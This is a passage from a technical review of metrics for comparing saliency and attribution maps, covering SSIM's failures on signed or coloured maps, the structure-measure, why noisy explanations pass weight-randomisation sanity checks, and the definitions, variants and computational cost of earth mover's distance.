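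*Perception-Augmented Databases for Effective Visual Analytics* lists a normalisation step for each of its other measures but none for SSIM. Omitting this step is reasonable when the maps already run from 0 to 1, as they do in that study, but it would not be safe for raw attribution scores.

Wang and colleagues defined SSIM for non-negative images, and with signed maps it can score two opposites as a perfect match. Take the map (0,0,4,4,0,0,−4,−4) and its exact opposite, which have a CC of −1. In every three-pixel window the two means have opposite signs, so the luminance term is −1. The covariance is also negative, so the product of the remaining terms is −1 and SSIM is 1. The usual constants lower this to 0.98. Adding 4 to both maps, so that zero becomes mid-grey and nothing is negative, changes the score to −0.59. Anyone who wants to keep the signs should make this shift first and use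 the same scale for both maps.

Another avoidable error is to compute SSIM on coloured heatmaps instead of the underlying scores. Baker, Pinard and Hammerling (2022), in *On a structural similarity index approach for floating-point data*, compared pictures of global surface temperature from a climate model. When they inverted the data, so that the hottest places became the coldest, the new picture still had an SSIM of 0.85 with the original. A constant map set to the average temperature scored 0.90. Both scored far lower on a modified SSIM that they developed to run directly on the data. They also warn that SSIM changes with the colour scheme and other plotting choices unrelated to the data.

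Converting a colour heatmap to grey can reverse the order of its saliency scores. With the usual conversion, pure yellow becomes a light grey of nearly 0.9 and pure red a dark grey of about 0.3. On a colour scale that runs from blue through yellow to red, the most salient pixels therefore become darker than the moderately salient ones around them. If the heatmaps are overlaid on the original photograph, the photograph they share also increases the measured similarity.

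### Resolution, software and the dispute over SSIM

The same two maps can score differently at different resolutions. *Understanding SSIM* compares a smooth ramp from black to white with its mirror image. The structure term is 0.86 at 256 × 256 pixels, −0.10 at 64 × 64 and −0.90 at 16 × 16. In the largest image, brightness changes so little within an 11-pixel window that the constants outweigh the covariance. Attribution maps are often smooth enlargements of coarse grids, so enlarging them further before comparison may raise SSIM without improving their agreement.

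The implementations that Venkataramanan and colleagues compared also differ in whether they shrink large images first, whether they use Gaussian or plain square windows, and how they treat the borders. On the 3,000-image test, the versions that shrink images first agreed best with human ratings. That result is a good reason to name the software and its settings, but it doesn't show that shrinking is right for saliency maps, where it can merge nearby peaks.

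The broader dispute is whether SSIM measures perception at all. Wang and colleagues linked the luminance term to Weber's law, under which the smallest brightness change people notice is roughly proportional to the background brightness. *Understanding SSIM* objects that the law concerns a stimulus against its background within one scene, not the difference between two separate images. It also finds no scientific support for using a correlation coefficient to capture what people perceive as structure. In one example, 6 brightness levels were added and subtracted in a fine checkerboard pattern in one image, and the pattern was reversed in the other. Many of the resulting SSIM values were negative, even though the researchers could see little or no difference between the images.

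Bovik, one of SSIM's inventors, co-wrote *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* the following year. It mainly compares software and is not a direct reply, but it keeps the argument from Weber's law and attributes SSIM's popularity to its high performance, natural definition and simplicity. This is a fair defence for photographs, since a measure can predict ratings well without being a model of vision. It gives little support to using SSIM on saliency maps, because those ratings were not of saliency maps.

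Venkataramanan and colleagues say that distortion only very rarely makes the correlation between matching patches of a photograph negative, but in saliency maps, a peak that is off by a few pixels is enough to make it negative. Negative correlations are a particular problem for multi-scale SSIM, a variant that computes contrast and structure at five resolutions, raises the results to fractional powers and multiplies them. As *Understanding SSIM* points out, a negative number raised to a fractional power is not a real number, so software may return an error value instead of a score.

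Another variant, complex wavelet SSIM, tolerates small shifts and rotations. *Understanding SSIM* describes this as undesirable for computer graphics, where edges must be in exactly the right place. The variant could suit saliency maps better, because a slightly shifted map would keep most of its score, but the score would not show how far the map had shifted.

### The structure-measure: SSIM for object masks

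In *Structure-measure*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2017) adapted SSIM to a narrower task, where the reference is a mask with 1s on an object and 0s everywhere else. They first tried ordinary SSIM on whole images and with sliding windows, and report that neither captured the similarity of object parts. Their replacement averages a region term and an object term.

For the region term, they split both maps into four blocks with a horizontal and a vertical line through the centre of the object in the mask. They compute SSIM without constants in each block, then weight each block by its share of the object. A block that contains none of the object gets zero weight, so it cannot inflate the term.

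The object term checks whether the map is bright and even over the object, and dark and even elsewhere. If the map's scores inside the object have mean $\bar x$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the foreground part is

$$O=\frac{2\bar x}{\bar x^2+1+2\lambda\sigma},$$

where Fan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 in their experiments. This equals 1 only if every object pixel has a score of 1. They invert both maps and apply the same formula to the background, then weight the two parts by area.

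A one-row version with two blocks instead of four ranks the maps in our example sensibly. With all map values divided by 4 so that G becomes a mask, A scores 0.49, C 0.42, the blank map 0.38 and B 0.18. A, the near miss, scores highest, but C, the flat map, is close behind because its fairly dark background raises its object term. On that term alone, C would score higher than A, 0.84 to 0.75.

Fan and colleagues compared the structure-measure with three established scores: average precision, the area under the curve (AUC), and a weighted F-measure, which combines precision and recall and weights errors by their location. In one test, a good measure should score the output of real saliency models higher than a generic blob in the centre of the image. On PASCAL-S, a set of 850 difficult images, the structure-measure scored the blob higher in 4.6% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the weighted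 F-measure, 12.1% for average precision and 15.8% for AUC. On another dataset, the weighted F-measure did slightly better, at 3.0% against 3.3% for the structure-measure. Another test replaced the mask with one from a different image and counted how often a good map's score went up. On PASCAL-S this happened 0.34% of the time with the structure-measure and 1.05% with the weighted F-measure.

The structure-measure did not come first in a test of robustness to small errors in the mask. Fan and colleagues argued that some of these errors, such as the loss of a thin leg, alter an object's structure, and three people agreed for 95 of the 100 most altered masks. Fan and colleagues then left the test out of their comparisons on other datasets. Their argument is plausible, but the result still matters to users whose masks have rough outlines.

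For the human test, they took images on which the structure-measure and the weighted F-measure ranked different maps first among ten. They removed pairs of maps that looked too similar, which left 50 pairs, and asked 45 people which map in each pair was more like the mask. On average, people chose the structure-measure's top map 63.69% of the time. In two similar studies, they preferred it to average precision's top map 72.11% of the time and to AUC's 73.56% of the time.

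Since chance is 50%, the lead over the weighted F-measure is moderate, and it applies only to visibly different maps on which the two measures disagreed. The study did not include CC, earth mover's distance, mutual information or ordinary SSIM, so it is not evidence that the structure-measure agrees with people better than they do. Participants judged resemblance to a solid object mask, but a blurred fixation map has no sharp outline and need not be uniform inside. The object term would therefore penalise a gaze prediction for gradual peaks that should be there.

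## Why noisy maps score well when SSIM tests explanations

In the parameter randomisation test, a low SSIM score is the good result, because an attribution map should change when random numbers replace the model's learned weights. But two noisy maps are almost never alike, so noise helps a method pass.

### The parameter randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on several networks, including Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They computed a map for the trained model, then randomised the layer nearest the output, recomputed the map and compared it with the original. They continued block by block towards the input, comparing maps each time, until no learned weights remained after 17 steps. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact.

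They measured similarity with SSIM, Spearman's rank correlation (with and without absolute values) and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the direction of the edges in each small cell of a map. They counted low similarity as a pass but set no cut-off.

The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map, also failed. On a model that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map with trained weights as with random ones. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

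In maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. SSIM stayed fairly high, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

GradCAM's result also depended on the measure. Adebayo and colleagues counted it as sensitive to the weights, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 stayed as high as those of the two methods that failed. This is probably because GradCAM maps are smooth, and smooth maps tend to keep some local similarity even when they change.

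To check that high SSIM scores meant something, Adebayo and colleagues also compared gradient maps for 50 images with random noise. The average SSIM was 0.0003, and pairs of noise maps scored between 0.0002 and 0.0008. These near-zero scores supported the use of high SSIM as a sign of similarity, but they also meant that a method producing random maps would pass the test almost perfectly.

### Why noise scores so low

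Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that this follows from the SSIM formula. Let $M$ be the map before randomisation and $M'$ the map after it. In each window, SSIM is the luminance term multiplied by

$$\frac{2\operatorname{cov}(M,M')+C_2}{s_M^2+s_{M'}^2+C_2}.$$

The theorem takes the expected means as fixed and assumes that the expected covariance is not negative. Under these conditions, the expected absolute SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, and its value there is at most

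$$\frac{C_2}{s_M^2+s_{M'}^2+C_2}.$$

With the variances also held fixed, covariance appears only in the numerator $2\operatorname{cov}(M,M')+C_2$, which is smallest when the covariance is zero. The score is then the bound multiplied by the luminance term. Since $2|ab|\le a^2+b^2$, the luminance term is at most 1 in absolute value, so it cannot raise the score above the bound.

Suppose the maps run from 0 to 1, so that $C_2$ is 0.0009, and both variances are 0.01. The bound is then 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.04, so pure noise gets a nearly perfect result on the test. The noise does need some contrast, because if both variances were 0.0001, $C_2$ would outweigh them and the bound would be 0.82.

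The proof uses expected values. In any one window, two noise maps will have some positive or negative covariance by chance, but this largely averages out over thousands of windows. Allowing negative covariance doesn't fix the test either, because uninformative noise still scores very close to zero.

A method whose maps are only partly noise can also benefit. If a method ignores the model, it could return the same edge map every time, plus fresh noise with $k$ times the variance of the edges. With equal means and negligible constants, the expected SSIM between two of its maps is roughly $1/(1+k)$, which is 0.5 when the noise and edges have equal variance and 0.1 when the noise has nine times the variance. An edge detector could therefore pass the test if someone added enough noise to its output.

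Running such a method twice on the same model would show that its maps are random. This check would miss the noise in real gradient maps, which is the same on every run for a given model and image. In deep networks with ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), gradients vary so erratically that they resemble noise, and changing the weights produces a different noisy pattern. Gradient × input has the same problem, as do integrated gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) to a lesser degree.

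The map depends on the weights in these cases, so it is fair to say the gradient passes the test. But a lower SSIM may only mean that one method is noisier than another, and Binder and colleagues conclude that the scores should not be used to rank methods.

### Two tests that disagree

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict with occlusion tests, which cover parts of the image and measure how the model's prediction changes. They used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and three networks. For each attribution map, they replaced the 30 regions with the highest average attribution scores, one by one, with patches from a blurred copy of the image. The faster the model's score for the class fell, the better the map had located the regions that affected the prediction.

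Guided backpropagation and several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) substantially outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. LRP passes the model's output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs to each unit. But under top-down randomisation with SSIM, both guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than the gradient methods.

Occlusion is not a perfect reference. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that partly blurred images are implausible inputs and that a different replacement would give different results. They defend it on the grounds that it examines the trained model, whereas randomisation creates a model that nobody would deploy. The conflict is a good reason not to reject a method on its SSIM score alone, although it does not prove that guided backpropagation is faithful.

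### What survives when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues' second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves some of the model's behaviour intact, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. This objection would apply even if the similarity measure were perfect.

They demonstrated this with VGG-16, another image classifier, by keeping its layers up to the twelfth and randomising the rest. Grass and the surface of a lake had little relevance before and after the randomisation, because the intact layers barely responded to them. Later layers can't use information that earlier ones have dropped, so a faithful map has to leave those areas dark both times.

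Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, every activation in one is at least 10 times as large as every activation in the other, and the next layer has random weights centred on zero. The theorem implies that the weaker group then has at most about a 3% chance of matching a positive contribution from the stronger one. Much of the output will still come from the same parts of the image, even though the output itself may change completely.

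Skip connections preserve even more, because they carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34 network, the class scores before and after were still clearly correlated, and the LRP map hardly changed. A method whose map changed a lot would have scored better on the test by misrepresenting the model.

Randomising from the bottom up avoids some of this. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) compared bottom-up and top-down randomisation on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Accuracy fell to chance after the first randomised layer in both orders, but SSIM fell faster from the bottom up and differed less between methods. Guided backpropagation also appeared much more sensitive to the weights in that order. But the ranking of methods changed only slightly, so the order of the layers does not explain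 most of the ranking.

Binder and colleagues accept the original premise that changing the weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the score only to decide whether randomisation had any effect. Passing the test is limited evidence, since noise passes too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, calls the test necessary but not sufficient.

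Some researchers still use SSIM as a graded score. In *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, Sriram and Conati (2023) define sensitivity as 1 − SSIM, averaged over layers and images. They call a method sensitive to a layer if SSIM falls below 0.99, a threshold they take from ratings of photographs. By the formula for an edge map with added noise, noise with slightly more than 1% of the edges' variance would push SSIM below that threshold, and more noise would keep raising the sensitivity score.

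### Keeping the signs

Part of the original result came from taking absolute values. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who found that integrated gradients, which they helped invent, passes the test if the scores keep their signs. Adebayo and colleagues' own rank correlations are consistent with this.

The reason is easiest to see with gradient × input. Suppose a tenth of an image's pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and we multiply the image by two independent sets of random gradients. The expected CC is 0 between the two signed maps but about 0.61 between their absolute values, because both maps are zero in the same places. Keeping the signs doesn't solve the noise problem, though, since independent signed noise also has a correlation of zero.

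The choice of model and task also matters. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tasks in the original experiments confounded the results. If a task leads both the trained and the random model to respond to the same object, similar maps are not good evidence that a saliency method ignores the weights.

### Averaging out noise or measuring entropy

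Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs. One, the Smooth test, makes 50 copies of the input with random noise added to each, averages the original model's saliency maps for them, does the same for the randomised model, and computes SSIM between the two averages. Averaging removes much of the erratic variation in the gradients. Using more than 50 copies made little difference.

Averaging raised SSIM strongly for the gradient-based methods and hardly changed it for guided backpropagation and one version of LRP, as Binder's theorem would predict. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the noise that averaging removes explains only about a tenth of the largest differences in this experiment. Averaging also changes the explanation, so the result may not apply to the noisy map that a user would see.

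The Efficient test drops SSIM altogether. It sorts a map's values into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the histogram, $H$, which is high when the values are spread evenly over many bins. The score is

$$\frac{H(M')-H(M)}{H(M)},$$

where $M'$ now comes from a fully randomised model. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more complex once the model knows nothing, so a positive score is good.

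They tried it with ten explanation methods and a control that produced random maps. No method was best across all datasets and networks. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the original finding. The random control improved on the SSIM results by ranking lower, but in some settings it still scored slightly better than LRP, GradCAM or SmoothGrad.

A histogram contains no information about position. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that scrambling a map's pixels leaves its histogram entropy the same. In the eight-pixel example, G, A and B each have two 4s and six 0s, so a map that changed from G to B would score 0, the same as a map that hadn't changed. If G turned into the flat map C, the score would be −1, the worst possible, even though a flat map is a reasonable explanation of a model that has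 learned nothing.

Hedström and colleagues also measured reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reliable test gives stable scores and rankings when the input or the weights change slightly, and different ones when they change drastically. Over 16 combinations of dataset, network and explanation methods, the average was 0.65 for the Efficient test, 0.62 for the Smooth test and 0.61 for the original. The original was never the best of the three, but on ImageNet alone the averages were nearly equal, at 0.62 for Efficient, 0.63 for Smooth and 0.62 for the original. This is weak evidence for either repair on photographs, and a test that is reliable in this sense doesn't necessarily measure faithfulness.

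### Would correlation or earth mover's distance help?

CC has the same problem, because it is also zero when the covariance is zero. Binder and colleagues prove the same for Spearman's rank correlation, and for squared error after scaling each map to have a mean square of 1. With that scaling, two unrelated maps whose means are near zero have a squared error of about 2, and Binder and colleagues measured values close to 2 for the gradient and integrated gradients.

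EMD behaves differently. The example also includes two noise-like rows, N₁ = (2,0,2,0,2,0,2,0) and N₂ = (2,0,0,2,2,0,0,2), with the same total as its other maps. In the table, each pair represents a map before and after randomisation, and EMD is the average distance that saliency has to move.

| Change in the map | CC | SSIM, whole row as one window | EMD | Change in histogram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
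| G to A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 pixel | 0 |
| G to B | −0.33 | −0.33 | 4 pixels | 0 |
| N₁ to N₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 pixels | 0 |

The noise changed the most by absolute CC or SSIM. It changed the least by EMD, because each bright pixel that disappears has a new one next to it. EMD would therefore stop fine-grained noise from counting as a large change, but it would also fail a noisy method that does depend on the weights, and it would favour methods with compact maps that can move a long way. Ordinary EMD also needs maps without negative values, so using it would mean discarding the signs that made such a difference for integrated gradients. These conclusions follow from the definition of EMD and a toy example, and an experiment on real attribution maps could reveal other problems.

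Recent papers have mostly moved towards correlation. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues' point that structure from the input survives top-down randomisation. It reports the rank correlation of absolute values and the correlation of gradient histograms instead. But the objection to SSIM applies to any similarity measure, and Binder and colleagues consider it especially serious for absolute values. Noisy maps also score well under rank correlation, as they do under SSIM.

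*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) keeps SSIM alongside the other two original measures. It acknowledges Binder's objections and sensibly describes the test as a "complementary diagnostic tool", but it still uses the scores to compare versions of its own method.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) measures how much a map depends on the learned weights by taking 1 minus the absolute correlation. Independent noise would score about 1, the maximum. In the table, the shift from G to B would score 0.67, no more than the one-pixel shift from G to A.

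Other papers report several measures, which can reveal problems that a single measure would miss. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), fully randomising a model with built-in explanations reduced the overlap between the top 10% of image patches to 0.109, almost exactly chance level, and made the rank correlation negative. The cosine similarity was still 0.963, which would look like a clear failure on its own, but it was high because the smooth, non-negative maps shared a background. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) reports a CC of 0.28, a cosine of 0.36 and an overlap of 0.04 after thresholding, and presents these as evidence that its maps depend on the learned weights.

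A separate check for noise makes a low score easier to interpret. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports a score of 0.051 for Ra-NEM, a network trained to produce attribution maps from another model's internal representations. Ra-NEM was the method least affected by small changes to the input, so noise is an unlikely explanation for its low score. But randomising the model scrambles the only information Ra-NEM receives, so its maps were likely to change.

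*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather forecasts made by neural networks, repeats the randomisation with five random seeds and plots the map most like the original, so that a method is less likely to pass by luck. It also compares the maps from both the trained and the randomised model with the input, to check directly whether a method is mostly copying the input.

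## Earth mover's distance: how far must the saliency be moved?

Earth mover's distance (EMD) treats one saliency map as piles of earth and the other as a set of holes. The score is the least work needed to fill the holes, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it travels. A peak that misses the reference by one pixel therefore adds less to the score than a peak that misses by four, even if neither overlaps the reference.

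Gaspard Monge posed the underlying problem in 1781. In 1989 Peleg and colleagues applied it to greyscale images by treating each pixel as a stack of pebbles, with more pebbles for brighter pixels. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000) gave the usual definition in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval* and used it to search photo collections. They mostly compared the colours or textures in two photographs, so their distances were differences in colour or texture. For saliency maps, the distances are between positions in the image, as they were for the pebbles.

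### Supplies, demands and flows

Let $p_i$ be the saliency at pixel $i$ of a map M (the supply) and $q_j$ the saliency at pixel $j$ of the reference G (the demand). The ground distance $d_{ij}$ is the cost of moving one unit from $i$ to $j$, usually the straight-line distance in pixels. The flow $f_{ij}$ is the amount that a plan moves from $i$ to $j$. The best plan has the lowest total work,

$$\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij},$$

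subject to four constraints:

- no flow is negative, $f_{ij}\ge 0$;
- no pixel sends more than it has, $\sum_j f_{ij}\le p_i$;
- no pixel receives more than it needs, $\sum_i f_{ij}\le q_j$;
- the plan moves as much as possible, $\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}=\min\left(\sum_i p_i,\ \sum_j q_j\right)$.

EMD is the work of the best plan divided by the total flow, so it is an average distance per unit of saliency.

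In the eight-pixel example, dividing each map by its total of 8 gives it a mass of 1, with half of G's mass on the third pixel and half on the fourth. We can turn A into G by leaving the half on the fourth pixel in place and moving the other half two pixels, from the fifth to the third. This gives a distance of ½ × 2 = 1 pixel. Moving both halves one pixel to the left also gives 1, so a picture of the flows may show only one of several equally good plans.

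B scores 4, because all its mass has to move four pixels, and the flat map C scores 1.75. The sum of absolute differences also ranks the near miss first, the flat map second and the far miss last. However, it gives the two-pixel miss, (0,0,0,0,4,4,0,0), the same score as B, whereas EMD gives it 2. Of the measures in this comparison, only EMD gets this order from how far the mass has to move.

The flat map still scores better than the map with the two-pixel miss, with an EMD of 1.75 compared with 2. Some of its mass is already in the right place and much of the rest is nearby, so a map that highlights no location can have a lower EMD than one with a slightly misplaced peak.

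### A shortcut that works in one dimension

For a single row, there is no need to search for the best plan. We add up each map's mass from left to right, take the difference between the two running totals at each pixel, and sum the absolute differences. For C and G this gives:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total of C | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
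| Running total of G | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Absolute difference | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

The last row sums to 1.75. The shortcut works because the difference after a given pixel, such as the fourth, is the net mass that has to cross from one side of that point to the other, and each crossing adds one pixel of travel.

Rubner and colleagues point out that this does not extend to two dimensions, where pixels have no single natural order. Flattening an image into one long row doesn't help, because in an image 224 pixels wide, a pixel and its neighbour directly below would end up 224 places apart.

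Another mistake is to compare histograms of brightness instead of positions. G, A and B have the same brightness histogram, so the distance between any two of them would be 0. The bins have to be pixels, which can be unclear in papers that describe EMD as a distance between the "histograms" of two saliency maps.

### When the totals differ

If one map has more mass than the other, Rubner's definition ignores the surplus. This is useful in image search, where the object of interest may fill only part of a photograph, but it can give absurd results for saliency maps. A map with a 4 at every pixel has an EMD of 0 from G, because its third and fourth pixels hold enough mass to match G. It also has an EMD of 0 from B, although the EMD between G and B is 4. EMD is therefore not a true metric when totals differ, since in a metric the distance between two maps can never exceed the sum of their distances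 to a third.

Pele and Werman (2008), in *A Linear Time Histogram Metric for Improved SIFT Matching*, add a penalty for the surplus and leave out the division by total flow:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{EMD}}=\min_{f}\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}+\alpha\left|\sum_i p_i-\sum_j q_j\right|\max_{i,j} d_{ij}.$$

They prove that this version is a metric if the ground distance is a metric and $\alpha$ is at least 0.5. In one of their examples, the original EMD between (1,0) and (1,7) is 0, while the new version with $\alpha=1$ gives 7.

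The penalty makes the score depend on scale again. With $\alpha=1$, the map of 4s scores 168, because it has a surplus of 24 over G and the longest distance in the row is 7. Doubling G creates a surplus of 8 and a score of 56. B has no surplus and scores only 32, since 8 units move four pixels each. A map with exactly the right shape can therefore score worse than one whose saliency is far from the right place, and the penalty grows with the size of the image. The penalty makes sense only if the totals carry information, such as the number of fixations in two gaze recordings.

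If each map sums to 1, the penalty is zero and the two definitions agree, as Gide, Dodge and Karam (2016) note in *The Effect of Distortions on the Prediction of Visual Attention*. Bylinskii and colleagues use the Pele and Werman formula but first divide each map by its total, so the penalty never applies. Dividing by the total is safer when two explanation methods produce scores on different scales.

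### Why exact EMD is slow

The number of possible flows is the square of the number of pixels. The eight-pixel row has 64, and a 224 × 224 map has about 2.5 billion. A solver can't handle the pixels one at a time, because the hole nearest to two piles may be too small for both, so the best destination for each pile depends on where all the others go.

Altschuler, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Near-linear time approximation algorithms for optimal transport via Sinkhorn iteration*, say that practical exact solvers take $O(n^3\log n)$ time for $n$ pixels, and that actual running times grow at the same rate. Doubling a map's width and height quadruples $n$, which multiplies the running time by more than 64.

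Pele and Werman measured even steeper growth in a 2009 follow-up, *Fast and Robust Earth Mover's Distances*. On greyscale images, the running time of Rubner's solver rose with roughly the 3.6th power of the number of pixels, so doubling an image's width and height would multiply the running time by about 150. A crude extrapolation to a 224 × 224 map gives about two years per comparison on their 2.8 GHz Pentium. Modern computers are much faster, but this growth helps explain why people rarely compute exact EMD on full-size maps.

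Rubner and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by summarising each photograph as a short list of weighted colour clusters, 8.8 on average. They advised against using EMD on histograms in general, because coarse bins make the ground distance less meaningful and fine bins make the computation slow. A saliency map is a histogram with one bin per pixel. One could reduce it to a few weighted peaks, but most users shrink the map or change the problem instead.

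### Shrinking the maps

Bylinskii and colleagues shrink both maps to 1/32 of their size. If this applies to each side, a 1024 × 768 map becomes a grid of 32 × 24 cells, which has about 590,000 possible flows instead of more than 600 billion. Even so, they found EMD slower than the other seven measures they studied.

Each cell is 32 pixels wide, slightly less than the 35-pixel blur in their fixation maps, so shrinking the maps removes little of the detail that remained after blurring. Shrinking also removes little detail from attribution maps enlarged from a coarse grid, such as those that Stefani and colleagues took from a 14 × 14 layer. It would erase most of the fine structure in gradient maps, whose values vary from pixel to pixel.

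Shrinking the maps also rounds distances. With simple block averaging, two peaks one pixel apart have an EMD of 0 if they fall in the same cell, but one cell's width if a boundary runs between them. In Rubner's own experiments, two simpler measures beat EMD in searches for photographs of horses when the colour histograms were coarse, but EMD did best when they were finer. Those bins held colours, so the result is only suggestive for maps of positions.

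### Capping the ground distance

Another option is to cap the distances at $T$ by replacing $d_{ij}$ with $\min(d_{ij},T)$. All moves of length $T$ or more then count the same, so Pele and Werman route them through a single shared hub instead of giving each its own connection. If each of the $N$ pixels has on average $K$ destinations closer than $T$, the number of connections falls from $N^2+N$ to $N(K+3)$. The result is exact for the capped distance.

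On pairs of 32 × 48 colour images, their method took 6 seconds per pair and Rubner's solver took 4,400 seconds. An experiment with uncapped distances on the same collection was still running after ten days. With the hub, running time on greyscale images grew roughly as the 2.3rd power of the number of pixels. At that rate, a 224 × 224 map would take about two hours on the same computer.

A cap also changes what the score means. The table gives EMD from G at unit mass, both with and without squaring the ground distances.

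| Version of EMD | A (near miss) | Two-pixel miss | B (far miss) | C (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.75 |
| Capped at 2 pixels | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Capped at 1 pixel | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Squared distance | 1 | 4 | 16 | 4.5 |

With a cap of 2, a three-pixel miss would score 2, the same as B. With a cap of 1, every move counts the same and EMD equals 1 minus histogram intersection (SIM), so the score depends only on overlap. The cap therefore sets the distance beyond which moving two peaks further apart no longer raises the score.

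Pele and Werman argue that capped distances are closer to how people perceive differences and less sensitive to outliers. When they searched 773 landscape photographs, described by the directions of their edges, capping improved the results considerably. A cap may not suit saliency maps, however, because a peak at the far side of the image could be a worse error than one just outside the object.

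Papers need to report the cap. According to Gide and colleagues, Judd and colleagues used a cap in an earlier benchmark of gaze models. Bylinskii and colleagues ran Pele and Werman's software without one, so the two sets of EMD scores are not comparable.

### Faster versions that approximate or change the distance

*EMD-L1* computes the earth mover's distance exactly for city-block distance, which measures movement along rows and columns. Saliency then needs to move only between neighbouring pixels, so the number of unknowns grows with the number of pixels, not its square. In tests, the running time grew with about the square of the number of bins. City-block distance overstates the length of a diagonal move by up to 41%, so moves of the same length can score differently depending on their direction.

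*Approximate earth mover's distance in linear time* scores two maps using weighted wavelet coefficients, which describe how the maps differ at several scales. The ratio of this score to the true EMD stays within fixed bounds, so the score can separate a good map from a terrible one, but it could rank two maps with similar EMDs in the wrong order.

The most widely used approximation comes from Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*. It rewards plans that spread the flow over many routes, by minimising

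$$\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\,d_{ij}-\frac{1}{\lambda}H(f),$$

where $H(f)=-\sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\log f_{ij}$ is the entropy of the flows and a larger $\lambda$ means less smoothing. The best plan then has the form $f_{ij}=u_i\,e^{-\lambda d_{ij}}\,v_j$. To find $u$ and $v$, the algorithm rescales the rows of the matrix $e^{-\lambda d_{ij}}$ to match the supplies, then the columns to match the demands, and repeats until both fit. The score is the work of the resulting plan, without the entropy term.

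Each round takes time proportional to $n^2$, and graphics processors do this kind of arithmetic quickly. *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020) gives a total time that grows as $n^2\log n$ for data of a fixed dimension. Altschuler and colleagues proved that the time is at most proportional to $n^2(L/\varepsilon)^3\log n$, where $L$ is the longest ground distance and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the permitted error therefore multiplies the bound by eight.

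Smoothing can give a map a non-zero distance from itself. When we compare G with itself, the smoothed plan swaps some mass between G's two bright pixels, and the score is $e^{-\lambda}/(1+e^{-\lambda})$. This is 0.27 pixels for $\lambda=1$ and 0.007 for $\lambda=5$. A map with a single bright pixel would score 0 against itself, so the error depends on the map.

On 20 × 20 images of handwritten digits, Cuturi found that the smoothed scores stayed about 10% above exact EMD even with little smoothing. Digit classification was also more accurate with the smoothed scores than with exact EMD, so differing from EMD is not always a disadvantage. For saliency maps, the main risk is comparing scores from papers that used different values of $\lambda$.

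Because pixels form a regular grid, the computation can be reduced further. *Massively scalable Sinkhorn distances via the Nyström method* (2018) describes earlier work that replaced the large matrix with repeated blurring and handled about 100 million points, as many as in a 10,000 × 10,000 image. Gaussian blurring corresponds to squared ground distances, which penalize long moves much more heavily. In the table above, this raises B's score from four times A's score to sixteen times.

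Sliced EMD reuses the one-dimensional shortcut by projecting both maps onto a line, comparing their running totals, and averaging the result over many directions. This is fast, but each projection loses the part of a displacement perpendicular to its line. If one map is the other shifted by 10 pixels, the sliced score is about 6.4 pixels, because the mean of $|\cos\theta|$ over all directions is $2/\pi$. Sliced scores are therefore not interchangeable with ordinary EMD scores, even when both are in pixels.

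### Negative scores have no mass

EMD requires nonnegative supplies and demands, so it can't be applied directly to signed attribution maps. For the map (0,0,4,4,0,0,−4,−4) and its negation, EMD is 0 if we take absolute values and 4 pixels if we set negative values to zero.

Adding 4 to both maps avoids negative values but gives a score of only 2. The constant adds mass that both maps share, and this mass doesn't have to move, so the average distance falls. Adding 10 to every pixel in the original example likewise lowers the EMD of A from 1 to 0.09 and that of B from 4 to 0.36.

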